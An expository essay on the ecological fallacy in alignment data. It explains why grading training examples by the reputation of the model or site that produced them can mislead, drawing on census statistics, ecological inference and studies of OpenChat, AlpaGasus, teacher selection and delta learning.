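# The ecological fallacy in alignment data: judging training examples by the reputation of their source

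## What a group's average says about one of its members

The ecological fallacy is the error of inferring something about individuals from a fact that holds only for groups or their averages. Social scientists have argued about it for most of a century, and it also occurs when developers judge training data for language models. Suppose a developer asks two models whether 91 is a prime number. The model with the better reputation says it is, and the weaker model says that 91 is 7 times 13. The developer has a million such answers and cannot read them, so she counts the stronger model's answer as the better one. She is right that the stronger model answers better on average, but in this case her rule puts the false answer into the training set as the good example and the true answer as the bad one.

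A *source* is the shared origin of a group of examples, such as the model that wrote them, the people who labelled them, or the website that published them. An *instance* is a single training example. The developer's grade was a *source-level label*, because she based it only on who wrote the answer. If she had multiplied 7 by 13 to check the answer, she would have made an *instance-level judgment*. Source-level labels take very little work, since one decision about a model or a website settles the grade of everything that came from it, and they are often right. How often depends on a few quantities that a developer can estimate from a modest sample. The mathematics comes mostly from mid-twentieth-century sociology and mental testing.

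Training methods use grades in different ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate given responses, and the grades determine which ones. Other methods use *preference pairs*: two responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. A developer can use many such pairs to train a *reward model*, which scores responses to guide the training of another model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the model directly to make chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones. If a pair is graded wrongly, training pushes the model both away from the good response and towards the bad one.

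### Robinson's census figures

In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), Robinson objected to a habit of his fellow sociologists. They wanted to know about individuals, such as who turned to crime or how women voted, but often had figures only for areas, so they correlated the areas' percentages and treated the result as a fact about individuals. Robinson called a correlation between group percentages an *ecological correlation*. He compared it with the correlation among individuals in a case where the 1930 United States census provided both.

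| Correlation with illiteracy | Among individuals | Among 48 states | Among 9 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

The census covered about 97 million people aged ten or over. About 16% of Black people and just under 3% of white people were illiterate, which gives a modest individual correlation of 0.203 between race and illiteracy. Five in six Black Americans could read, but someone who applied the regional correlation of 0.946 to individuals would conclude that race almost completely determined whether a person could read.

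Foreign birth is the stranger case because its correlation with illiteracy changes sign between individuals and states. Roughly 10% of immigrants and 3% of the native-born were illiterate, yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. Immigrants had tended to settle where the native population was well schooled. In 2011 Manfred te Grotenhuis, Rob Eisinga and S. V. Subramanian found that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data. The corrected state correlation for foreign birth is −0.46, so the sign still reverses.

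Robinson's explanation needs only a two-by-two table. New England had 6.7 million people in the relevant age range, of whom 76,000 were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. The regional percentages are calculated from these totals alone, so they would be the same whether none of the 76,000 Black residents were illiterate or all of them were. The true number was about 4,000, which appears only in the table's cell for people who were both Black and illiterate. An ecological correlation is calculated only from the totals, so it leaves out the inner cells that an individual correlation depends on.

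Robinson also showed why the correlation grows as the areas get bigger, from 0.773 for states to 0.946 for regions. Merging small areas averages out much of the variation among individuals but keeps the broad differences between places. The same will tend to happen with training data. A developer who groups answers by the company that built the model should expect a stronger correlation between reputation and quality than one who groups the same answers by model version.

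He was not the first to make the point. *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, quotes an article in which Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer say that the psychologist E. L. Thorndike made it in 1939. They credit the phrase "ecological fallacy" to Selvin, who used it in 1958.

### Correlations and single cases

The term "ecological fallacy" now covers two mistakes. In the strict sense, it means taking a correlation among groups for a correlation among individuals. *Bats, bugs, and babies*, a comment on a study that used county-level data, illustrates this with sixteen invented individuals in four groups. The group means of two variables correlate at 0.998, but the individual values correlate at −0.072. A developer would make this mistake if they found that models' leaderboard scores correlate almost perfectly with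 the average quality of their answers, and concluded that the scores predict the quality of individual answers just as well.

The looser mistake is the fallacy of division, which is assuming that something true of a whole is also true of a part. Aristotle discussed it, and it doesn't have to involve a correlation. Someone commits it by concluding that an answer is good because the model that gave it is good. The verdict on 91 was another example of this fallacy.

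Both mistakes come from judging each member by the group average, but the average also has valid uses. "This answer is probably good, because most of this model's answers are" is a sound inference if "probably" reflects the right probability. And when the choice is between whole sources, such as which of two models to pay for a million answers, it is right to compare their averages.

### Working back from groups to members

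Researchers who have only group data have long tried to estimate rates within the groups, and their difficulties show how much this requires them to assume. The usual tool is *ecological regression*, which Leo Goodman proposed in 1953. *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* (Zax, 2018) starts from an identity that is easy to apply to web data. For each website, let x be the share of pages that an AI system wrote and y the share of all pages that are acceptable. Let a be the acceptable share among the AI-written pages and b the acceptable share among the rest. Then y = ax + b(1 − x). A developer who knows x and y for a site has one equation and two unknowns. Goodman's method pools the sites, fits a straight line to y plotted against x, and uses the line's height at x = 1 to estimate a and its height at x = 0 to estimate b.

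Those readings are right only if a and b do not drift as x changes. Freedman, Klein and colleagues (1990), in *Ecological regression and voting rights*, called this the *constancy assumption*. They had worked for the defence in a suit against Los Angeles County, where the plaintiffs used ecological regression to estimate how Hispanic residents voted. About 54% of Hispanic registrants were Democrats in precincts with few Hispanic residents, compared with about 90% in heavily Hispanic precincts. The method put one candidate's support among Hispanic voters at 231%. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, give a weaker condition that is enough for estimating overall rates: a and b may vary from place to place so long as the variation is unrelated to x and to the size of the place. This condition can also fail badly. In North Carolina in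 1968, the segregationist George Wallace did best in counties with large Black populations, because white voters there favoured him more. The group data will not reveal such failures because, as Gnaldi, Tomaselli and Forcina (2015) point out in *Ecological fallacy and covariates*, the errors around a fitted line are always uncorrelated with x, whether or not the assumption holds. Zax argues that squared and interaction terms allow some tests, but these depend on having the right form for the drift.

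Also in 1953, Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis took a more cautious approach and worked out what the totals prove without any assumptions. If a share T of a source's answers are acceptable, and a subgroup makes up a share X of all its answers, then the acceptable share within the subgroup must be at least (T − (1 − X))/X, or zero if that is negative, and at most T/X, or one if that is larger. For example, if 70% of a model's answers are acceptable and 60% of all its answers concern programming, then between 50% and 100% of the programming answers are acceptable. These bounds cannot be wrong, but Jiang, King and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, describe them as generally rather wide. They added an assumption about how rates drift and, on datasets that passed their checks, narrowed the bounds by about 45% on average while still capturing the true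 value more than 97% of the time. The bounds are useless for judging a single answer, because once a source has produced one good answer and one bad one, they run from 0 to 1 for each of its answers.

### How much of the variation lies between sources

Graders of training data are better off than these researchers, because they can open the table and look inside. A simple model helps to decide when that is worth the trouble. Write the quality of an instance as

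quality = source mean + deviation

where the deviation is whatever makes this answer better or worse than its source's usual standard. The *within-source spread* is the size of these deviations, and their standard deviation measures it. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of all variation in quality that lies between sources:

intraclass correlation = variance of source means / (variance of source means + variance of deviations)

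Suppose graders score answers on a ten-point scale, different models' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and individual answers vary around their own model's average with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The intraclass correlation is then 0.25/(0.25 + 2.25) = 0.1, so a tenth of the variance is between models and nine tenths is among answers by the same model.

Now let reputation correlate with the source means at 0.95, which would be an excellent leaderboard. Every answer from a source carries the same reputation, so reputation has no connection with the deviations and can predict only the source mean. Its correlation with the quality of single answers is then

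0.95 × √0.1 ≈ 0.30

because the covariance stays the same while the standard deviation of quality grows by a factor of √10. Put as shares of variance, reputation accounts for about 90% of the differences between sources' averages and 9% of the differences between answers. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5 the figure of 0.95 would shrink only to 0.67, and with 0.9 to about 0.90.

Robinson's general formula gives the same result when one of the two variables is constant within each group, and it shows that the sign cannot change in that case. If a reputation correlates positively with source averages, it must also correlate positively with the quality of single answers over the whole pool, even if only weakly. A reversal like the one for foreign birth requires a variable that differs among members of the same group, such as answer length. Models that write longer answers could be better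 on average even though each model's longer answers are worse than its shorter ones.

The intraclass correlation depends on which sources and prompts are pooled. If a pool contains a ten-year-old chatbot and three current systems, most of the variation will lie between sources. Removing the chatbot lowers the correlation, even though the other three systems haven't changed. To estimate the correlation, a developer grades a random sample of answers from each source. The averages of small samples vary by chance, which makes the sources look more different than they are, so she has to subtract this extra variance. With 25 graded answers per model and the spread assumed above, chance adds 2.25/25 = 0.09 to a true variance between models of 0.25. Grading errors have the opposite effect on the estimate, because they increase the apparent variation within sources and make the correlation look too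 low.

Leaderboards look reliable because a score averaged over thousands of answers is precise: the deviations of individual answers cancel out. But a developer grading one answer needs to know how that answer deviates from the average, and the score doesn't show this.

### The chance that the better source wins

Preference data call for a comparison. When answers from a better source A and a worse source B meet in a pair, how often is A's the better one? Suppose quality follows a bell curve within each source, with means μA and μB and standard deviations σA and σB, and suppose that the two deviations are independent. The difference between the two answers then also follows a bell curve, with mean μA − μB and variance σA² + σB². A's answer is better whenever the difference is above zero, so

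P = Φ((μA − μB)/√(σA² + σB²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. With means of 7 and 6 and standard deviations of 1, the fraction is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 and P is 76%. A developer who always marks the larger model's answer as chosen is betting on a probability of this kind, and here she would be wrong in about one pair in four.

Real pairs depart from these assumptions in ways that can raise or lower P. Both answers respond to the same prompt, and a hard prompt tends to lower both scores. If the deviations correlate at 0.5, the variance of the difference falls from 2 to 1 and P rises to 84%. The shape of the score distribution also matters. If a model scores 5 on four answers out of five and 10 on the fifth, it averages 6 but loses 80% of its pairs against a model that scores 5.5 every time.

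### What wrong labels do to training

How much harm a 24% error rate does depends on where the errors fall. Let the label y be +1 if the first answer of a pair is truly better and −1 if it is worse. Let d be the difference between the two answers in some feature, such as the number of correct steps. The simplest training signal is the average of y × d over all pairs, which measures how strongly the feature goes with being better. The first update has this form both in DPO and in a reward model that starts by giving every response the same score.

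Suppose each label is wrong with probability e, whatever the pair contains. The expected label is then

(1 − e) × y + e × (−y) = (1 − 2e) × y

and the whole signal shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e. Its direction does not change. At an error rate of 24% the factor is 0.52, and a weak signal needs about 1/0.52², or 3.7, times as many pairs to stand out equally clearly from the noise. Later in training the rule is no longer exact, since the updates stop being linear in the label, but moderate random error still acts mostly as a weakening. The next table joins this factor to the formula for pairs, for two sources with equal spread.

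| Gap between averages, in within-source standard deviations | Better source's answer wins | Label is wrong | Signal left if errors were independent of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 57% | 43% | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 36% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 24% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 92% | 8% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 98% | 2% | 0.97 |

The right-hand column seldom applies to source-level labels, because their errors depend on content. Even a strong model is worse than its rival on some subjects and question types. Suppose the error rate is 10% on four fifths of the prompts and 80% on the remaining fifth. The overall rate is again 24%. On most prompts the factor is 1 − 0.2 = +0.8, so training favors the better answer. On the remaining fifth it is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so training teaches the model to prefer the worse answer. Collecting ten times as many pairs makes the model learn that wrong preference more reliably. It also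 reinforces any habit that all of A's answers share, such as a stock opening phrase, because the habit appears on the chosen side of every pair, including the pairs that A should have lost.

### When the average reflects the topics

Even the average can mislead a developer about which source is better. Suppose two models have each written a thousand answers, and the developer has counted the acceptable ones.

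| | Small talk | Mathematics | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 720 of 800 (90%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
| Model B | 190 of 200 (95%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 590 of 1,000 (59%) |

Model B is better than model A at both small talk and mathematics, yet A's overall average is 21 points higher. Users brought most of their easy requests to A and most of their hard ones to B, so the overall averages mainly compare small talk with mathematics. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A developer who preferred A's answers because of its higher overall average would be choosing the weaker model on both topics.

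If both models answer the same prompts, the mix of topics is identical and this reversal cannot occur between their averages. Preference pairs meet this condition because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. But a reputation usually comes from elsewhere, such as a public leaderboard or an earlier product's traffic, and reflects the mix of topics there. Comparing the sources topic by topic removes the problem only for the topics that the developer thought to separate.

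### Weighing reputation against inspection

Most developers have something between blind trust in a source and perfect knowledge of each instance. They have a reputation and a rough reading of the instance itself, perhaps a score from a hurried annotator. The psychologist Truman Kelley gave a formula for the same problem in mental testing, where an examiner has one pupil's imperfect mark and the average of the pupil's group. Applied to training data it reads

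best estimate = w × reading + (1 − w) × source mean

where w is the reliability of the reading: the variance of true quality within the source, divided by that variance plus the variance of the reading's errors.

Suppose a source's answers average 7 with a standard deviation of 1, and an annotator gives one of them a 4. If the annotator's errors have a standard deviation of 2, the weight w on the annotator's score is 0.2 and the best estimate is 6.4, so a score this noisy should change the estimate only slightly. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate is 5.5. If it is 0.5, w is 0.8 and the estimate falls to 4.6. With the same careful annotator and a source that averages 6, the estimate would be 4.4, so a one-point difference between sources now changes the estimate by only 0.2 points. The same problem applies to annotators, because w reflects their average accuracy, which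 may not match the accuracy of one person's label.

When w is 1, learning an example's source after inspecting it does not change the estimate of its quality. Someone who has multiplied 7 by 13, for instance, can judge the claim that 91 is not prime without knowing which model made it. A complete check of a proof comes close to meeting this condition. A test suite that exercises half of a program does not, because the author's record is still evidence about the untested half. At the other extreme, when a source's examples hardly differ from one another, w is close to zero, and even a fair-sized sample of inspections will mostly confirm the average.

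The source of a text never changes its quality. If two models produce the same answer word for word, the answers are equally good, and any difference between a grader's estimates of their quality comes from what the grader has not checked.

### The opposite error

A developer who judges every training example on its own and ignores its source risks a different error, the *atomistic fallacy*. *Eight characteristics of rigorous multilevel implementation research*, a guide for health researchers, defines this as analysing an association among individuals and then drawing conclusions about groups. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* describes the belief behind it among epidemiologists, that associations among individuals are inherently more truthful than those among groups, and traces this belief partly to decades of warnings about Robinson.

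Robinson's own data provide an example. According to Harvard Medical School, S. V. Subramanian, Nancy Krieger and their co-authors reanalyzed the data after adding information about the states. States with legal segregation had higher illiteracy among both Black and white residents, and the effect was stronger for Black residents. An analyst with only a list of people's races and literacy statuses would have found the modest correlation of 0.203 but missed the effect of the laws, because records about individuals don't include the laws of their states.

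Sets of training examples also have properties that no single example has. Suppose a model is asked a thousand times for a number between one and ten, and it answers seven six hundred times. Each seven is a good answer, and a grader who sees them one at a time will pass every one, but a model trained on the whole set will learn to favour seven.

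## Grading an answer by the name of the model that wrote it

Many open language models of 2023 learned to chat from ShareGPT, a collection of about 70,000 conversations with OpenAI's models that users had posted online. The conversations had no grades, but each came with the name of the model that had answered. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, had answered in about 6,000 of them and the weaker GPT-3.5 in the other 64,000. *OpenChat* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used those names as grades, giving every GPT-4 response a reward of 1 and every GPT-3.5 response a lower fixed reward, whatever the response contained. OpenChat needed no preference pairs, but other developers apply the same rule to pairs by marking the larger model's response as chosen.

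Researchers call a model that produces training data the *teacher* and the model that learns from it the *student*. OpenChat's student was the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). OpenChat used the source's name in two separate ways and measured what each one added.

### From a source's name to a weighted loss

Wang and colleagues began with a standard objective from reinforcement learning: raise the average reward of the student's responses, minus a penalty for departing from a reference model. The reference is usually the student as it was before fine-tuning. OpenChat uses the pattern of the training data instead, written π_c(y | x, c), which is the probability that source c gives response y to prompt x. The student that does best on this objective satisfies

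π*(y | x, c) ∝ π_c(y | x, c) × exp(r_c/β)

where r_c is the reward for source c and β sets the strength of the penalty. To bring the student close to π*, training maximises the average over all conversations of

exp(r_c/β) × log π_θ(y | x, c)

where π_θ is the student's own probability. This is ordinary SFT with a weight on each example, so it needs no reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues simply set the weight to 1 for GPT-4 and 0.1 for GPT-3.5. The 6,000 GPT-4 conversations then had a total weight of 6,000 and the 64,000 others a total of 6,400, which raised GPT-4's share from about 9% to about 48%.

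The c in π_θ(y | x, c) is a tag naming the source, and during training it came before every speaker's turn. When the finished student answered users, the developers always inserted GPT-4's tag so that the student would answer as it had learned to from GPT-4's conversations.

The formula for π* implies that the rewards should matter less than the tag. Within one source, the factor exp(r_c/β) is the same for every response, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one, and π* equals π_c. The ideal student under GPT-4's tag therefore imitates GPT-4, whatever the rewards are. In practice, the rewards can still affect which source a student of limited size and training fits more closely.

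### The tag and the weight

The authors trained versions of the student without the tag, without the weights, and with neither. The scores below are percentage win rates against older OpenAI models, averaged over three benchmarks in which a language model picks the better response.

| | Equal weights | Weights of 1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No source tag | 52.7 | 60.5 |
| Source tag | 74.0 | 77.3 |

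The tag alone added 21.3 points to plain SFT, and the weights alone added 7.8. The weights added only 3.3 points when the tag was in place.

Another version trained on the GPT-4 conversations alone and averaged 64.5 on three benchmarks. (The three scores printed beside that figure average 67.9, so one of the figures must be wrong.) It beat plain SFT on all the conversations, which suggests that the GPT-3.5 conversations did harm when they weren't labeled. But the tagged student, which also trained on all the conversations, did better still, so the GPT-3.5 conversations contained something useful that was lost when they were discarded.

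A weight of 0.1 treats every GPT-3.5 response as a poor example, including the excellent ones. A tag only records which model wrote the response. With tags, the student can learn facts and the habit of following instructions from both sources, and learn separately how the two tend to differ. Asking the student for responses like GPT-4's is a request about a group, so it is appropriate to rely on knowledge of the group. Inserting GPT-3.5's tag instead of GPT-4's when making the request reduced performance substantially.

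Some of the gain may come from GPT-4, which judged all three benchmarks and could have favoured a student that imitated it. When the authors repeated one benchmark with GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 as judges, OpenChat still beat the other open models of its size. OpenChat also scored 36.4% on AGIEval, a set of exam questions with fixed answers, against 35.0% for Llama 2 before fine-tuning. That gain is small, but the three rival fine-tuned models all scored below Llama 2.

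### What the name leaves out

To test whether GPT-4's conversations were better, Wang and colleagues drew 128 from each source and had GPT-4 score every response from 1 to 10. GPT-4's conversations scored higher overall and included more high-scoring ones. A sample of 128 per source is enough to compare averages, because the chance error in the difference is only about an eighth of the within-source standard deviation. But GPT-4 was grading its own responses against another model's. The two sets of conversations also came from different users with different questions, so the gap may partly reflect the topics. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that judging quality by source "may be overly simplistic" and suggested basing rewards on the quality of each data point.

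Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, graded the Alpaca dataset one response at a time. The dataset pairs 52,002 instructions with responses from a single teacher, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. ChatGPT rated the accuracy of each response from 0 to 5, and the researchers kept the 9,229 (18%) that scored at least 4.5. One rejected response answered a request to design a company logo with a placeholder meaning "no output". Another answered a question about whether a banana was an animal or a vegetable with "Animal", then called it a vegetable.

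A student trained on the 9,229 examples that passed the filter did better than one trained on all 52,002. Three people compared the 13-billion-parameter versions on 160 prompts, and by majority vote the student trained on the filtered set won 63, tied 64 and lost 33. It also beat a student trained on 9,000 randomly chosen examples, so the smaller size of the set doesn't explain the gain.

The pass rate understates the teacher's quality. Lowering the threshold to 4.0 let about 39,000 responses through, and the published examples that scored 4.0 are sound answers that ChatGPT marked down for lack of detail. Filtering also lowered the larger student's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 47.9 to 46.1. It removed 88% of the programming examples, compared with 82% of the whole set, and the smaller student's coding skills did not improve.

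Chen and colleagues then applied the filter to GPT-4's responses to the same instructions, and 13,721 of them, about 26%, passed. Using a much stronger model raised the pass rate by only eight or nine percentage points. When the two sets are pooled, the model's name accounts for about 1% of the variance in whether an answer passed. ChatGPT's grading errors make this share look smaller than it is, and ChatGPT may have missed some of what made GPT-4's answers better. Even so, grades varied far more within each source than between the two.

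### Whether the stronger model teaches better

A teacher's reputation usually comes from benchmarks of how well it answers questions, but a developer choosing a teacher wants to know how well a student will perform after imitating it. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, tested how closely the two agree. They had 20 teachers answer the same 100,000 instructions, trained five small students on each teacher's answers, and scored the students on two benchmarks of instruction following.

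Larger teachers often produced worse students than smaller ones from the same family. Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters was a better teacher than the 27-billion version for almost every student, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion was better than the version with 405 billion. In a separate comparison on other instructions, a student of GPT-4 averaged 5.7%, while students of the 9-billion Gemma and of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B averaged 14.9% and 16.2%. The researchers suspected that GPT-4's shorter answers had led its student to give shorter answers, which the automated judges rated lower. Length may not explain the whole gap, because on the score that corrects for it, GPT-4's student still got 6.6% and Qwen's got 19.2%.

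A weaker model can also be the better teacher for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on training data for such models, mostly with 31,600 examples and a 7-billion-parameter student. DeepSeek-R1, the usual teacher at the time, led QwQ-32B by 9% on a programming benchmark, 8% on graduate-level science questions and 23% on an engineering entrance exam. Yet QwQ's students scored higher on average, by 1.9 points when trained on code questions and 2.6 when trained on mathematics questions. With the mathematics questions, QwQ's student scored 71.6 in mathematics against 64.8 for R1's student, but 10.9 in coding against 14.9.

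In two more reports, a stronger teacher produced a weaker student. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 on a benchmark and produced the weakest student, at 19.7. A mid-ranked teacher that answered the same prompts produced the best student, at 22.8. *Ministral 3* (2026) trained small models to reproduce the output of larger ones and, in pretraining, got better results from Mistral Small 3.1 than from the much stronger Mistral Medium 3.

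The top-ranked model is sometimes the best teacher. *MedPsy* (2026), which introduces a family of small medical models, compared three teachers shortlisted by reputation and chose Baichuan-M3-235B, which had the highest average accuracy and led by 6 to 12 points on a test of open-ended medical answers. A comparison of students trained under identical conditions then confirmed the choice.

Guha and colleagues applied that kind of test to the questions in a training set as well. They kept R1 as the teacher and varied only where the questions came from, using 27 sources for code, 21 for mathematics and 14 for science. The best and worst code sources produced students whose average scores differed by 17.2 points. Students trained on questions from the two best code sources averaged 41.3, compared with 36.4 for a mixture of sixteen. Choosing by source worked because the researchers had measured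 each source by training on a sample from it. A plausible rule of thumb, such as judging questions by whether a person or a model wrote them, would have done worse. The two best mathematics sources scored 58.8 and 58.5, and a language model had generated the questions in one while people had written those in the other.

### A good answer and a useful one

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* that teachers with higher accuracy did not consistently produce more accurate students, even when every student learned from correct answers to the same questions. They kept only the mathematics questions that all nine teachers had answered correctly. This removed one possible reason for a strong model to be a poor teacher, which is that it gives more wrong answers on the training questions than its benchmark scores suggest.

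The quality of an answer depends on the question and the answer, but its usefulness also depends on the student. Xu and colleagues compare a good answer that doesn't suit the student to an excellent college textbook given to a primary school pupil. The teacher's name affects neither quality nor usefulness, but it can help predict how well an answer will suit a student, because a teacher's answers tend to have similar lengths and step sizes. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, for instance, students' chains of reasoning were about as long as their teachers'.

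Hu and colleagues estimated the usefulness of each correct answer from how large a change it would force on the student. Computing that change exactly is expensive, so they used an approximation:

cost = (1 − λ) × d_A² × ‖μ_A‖² + λ × d_A × d_Q × (μ_A · μ_Q)

Here d_A measures how improbable the answer is under the student model, as the average negative log-probability of its tokens (words or pieces of words), and d_Q does the same for the question. The student represents each token internally as a vector, or list of numbers. Scaling these vectors to equal length and averaging them gives μ_A for the answer and μ_Q for the question. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. The penalty is larger when the answer is improbable under the student model and when its tokens would change the student's parameters in similar directions.

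For each question, they ranked the correct answers by cost, trained the student on one drawn at random from the lowest-cost fifth, and ranked the answers again with the updated student. With 30 teachers on the mathematics questions, this method had a higher average score across six tasks than every rival for each of the three Qwen students in the main comparison. The closest rival was GRACE, which finds the teacher that best fits a student. For the 7-billion-parameter student, choosing a teacher with GRACE scored 56.8, only 3.5 points below the 60.3 scored by choosing answers individually.

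Answers from one teacher can also differ in usefulness. For open-ended instructions, Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the candidate responses, ten per instruction. The 7-billion-parameter student scored between 60.1 and 68.6 on an instruction-following test, depending on the method used to select among them.

Estimates that need less computation evaluate each teacher as a whole. Xu and colleagues divided the average score that a reward model gave a teacher's answers by 1 + 3L, where L is the average loss, a measure of how improbable those answers were under the student model. The result ranked teachers much as actual training did, with an average rank correlation of 0.89. But the reward model's average score alone reached 0.87, so including the student's loss helped only slightly. With a weaker reward model, the correlation was only 0.57. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) avoids generating complete answers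 from every teacher by selecting the teacher whose answers have the lowest average loss over their early tokens, as measured by the student's pretrained model.

### Judging examples one at a time

If a source's name leaves out so much, checking each answer ought to help, but in *OpenThoughts* it mostly did not. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers, applied a filter, and trained on 31,600 of those that remained. For mathematics questions, the average scores were:

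| How the authors chose the answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Kept all 63,200 | 41.9 |
| Chose half at random | 41.6 |
| Kept the shortest answers | 41.1 |
| Kept answers that a GPT model verified | 40.0 |
| Removed answers with long paragraphs | 38.0 |

On code and science questions, some filters beat the random half, but none clearly beat keeping everything. In an experiment on an earlier dataset, a 7-billion-parameter student scored higher when trained on unverified answers than on verified ones (45.0 versus 41.9), while a 32-billion-parameter student scored higher when trained on verified answers (64.5 versus 62.1).

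A filter also changes which questions remain, and this may explain part of the result. Automatic checks that compare final answers work badly on proofs, for example, and removing proof questions from that earlier dataset lowered the average from 41.9 to 39.4. Alpaca was also a different kind of pool because it contained blank responses and obvious errors that a filter could easily catch. Guha and colleagues had more success when they filtered by question. Keeping code questions that a language model rated as difficult and mathematics questions that drew long responses raised averages by 6% and 4%, respectively, over random selection.

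Scores for individual answers can also be noisy. Hu and colleagues tested RSR, an existing measure of how well training data suits a student, both in its standard form and in a version that scores each answer separately. The answer-by-answer version did worse for all three students, scoring 41.9 against 46.9 with the largest. Noise is a likely reason, since Kelley's formula moves an estimate closer to the group's average when individual readings are unreliable. Xu and colleagues also found little benefit from picking single answers. They had one teacher write five responses to each instruction and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. One student averaged 13.9 after training on these, 13.8 on randomly sampled responses and 12.0 on the lowest-scoring ones. However, they used the reward model whose averages had done worst at ranking teachers.

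It is hard to say which measure of single examples is best. Liu, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Take the Essence and Discard the Dross*, reviewed a dozen selection methods and found that the experimental settings varied too widely for easy comparison. In October 2026, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, compared four simple measures under matched conditions:

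- the length of the example
- the response ratio, which is the length of the response divided by the length of the prompt
- semantic density, which is higher when the response uses rarer words
- alignment, which is how close in meaning the response is to the prompt

For each measure, the researchers sorted the examples, split them into three parts with equal numbers of tokens, and trained a separate model on each part. They used two base models and two datasets, for a total of 48 runs. The response ratio was the most reliable measure. Models trained on examples with high ratios became better at predicting the responses in held-out data. Sorting by a language-model judge's scores produced much less clear differences between the parts.

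Alignment looked useful in one dataset, but much of its success came from the response ratio. In that dataset, 49% of the examples with the highest ratios were also in the top third for alignment. In the other, 49% were in the middle third, which did best there. When the high-ratio examples were removed and the rest sorted again, the middle third lost its advantage. Removing the high-alignment examples barely changed the results for the response ratio.

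The study covers only early training, with one random seed, a tenth of each dataset and models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. The response ratio also measures usefulness rather than quality. The student learns mainly from predicting the response, so with a fixed number of tokens, longer responses give it more to learn from. A correct one-letter answer to a long multiple-choice question has the same very low response ratio as a wrong one.

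## Marking the larger model's answer as the better one

The chosen answer in a preference pair only has to be better than the rejected one, even if both are poor, whereas an answer that a student imitates has to be good. Reputation is better suited to labeling pairs, because a developer who knows which of two models is stronger can produce millions of them without reading any. The strongest support for source-level labels comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), in which a student trained on pairs from two small models did as well as one trained on pairs that GPT-4o had judged.

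### The recipe

Geng and colleagues started from Tülu 3, an openly published recipe for training chat models. Its developers collected answers to about 271,000 prompts from strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more. GPT-4o then scored the answers, and this step alone cost about $10,000. For each prompt, the developers marked the highest-scoring answer as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected.

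The new recipe keeps the prompts and drops both the strong models and the judge:

1. Remove duplicate prompts, which leaves 264,806.
2. Have one small model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, answer every prompt, and mark all its answers as chosen.
3. Have the next smaller model in the family, with 1.5 billion parameters, answer the same prompts, and mark all its answers as rejected.
4. Train the student on these pairs with DPO.

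Nobody compares the two answers at any point. Producing them took about 6% of the computation that the original answers needed.

The student was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu trained with supervised fine-tuning but not yet on preference pairs. It averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks before the experiment.

| Preference pairs | Score of the model behind the chosen answers | Score of the model behind the rejected answers | Student after training |
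|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | several strong models | several strong models | 63.0 |

The lead of 0.4 points over the original data means little, since nearly all of it comes from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges open-ended answers. On the other ten benchmarks, both students average 66.1. The tie is still notable because one side used GPT-4o and the other used a model no better than the student. Even answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, which scored 11.4 points below the student, raised the student's score by 2.1 points when paired with worse ones.

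Imitating such weak answers does harm. In a pilot study, Geng and colleagues took an existing preference dataset and removed every response written by a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. Llama 3.1 8B initially averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. Its average fell to 56.1 after SFT on the chosen responses and rose to 64.5 after DPO on the pairs. Their *delta learning hypothesis* holds that a student can learn from the difference in quality, or delta, between two answers even when neither is better than what it already produces.

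### Reversing the labels

A toy experiment shows how a student model can go beyond its training examples. Geng and colleagues treated the number of bold section headings in a response as the quality to improve. Before this training, Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 headings per response. After SFT on responses with three headings, it averaged 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was marked better than one with two, it averaged 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. With the labels reversed, the average fell to 1.1. When both responses had three headings, the average was 6.1, close to where it started.

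The pairs trained the student to use more headings but set no limit on how many. In the same way, weak answers can improve a strong student, but a small habit shared by all the chosen answers can also become a large one.

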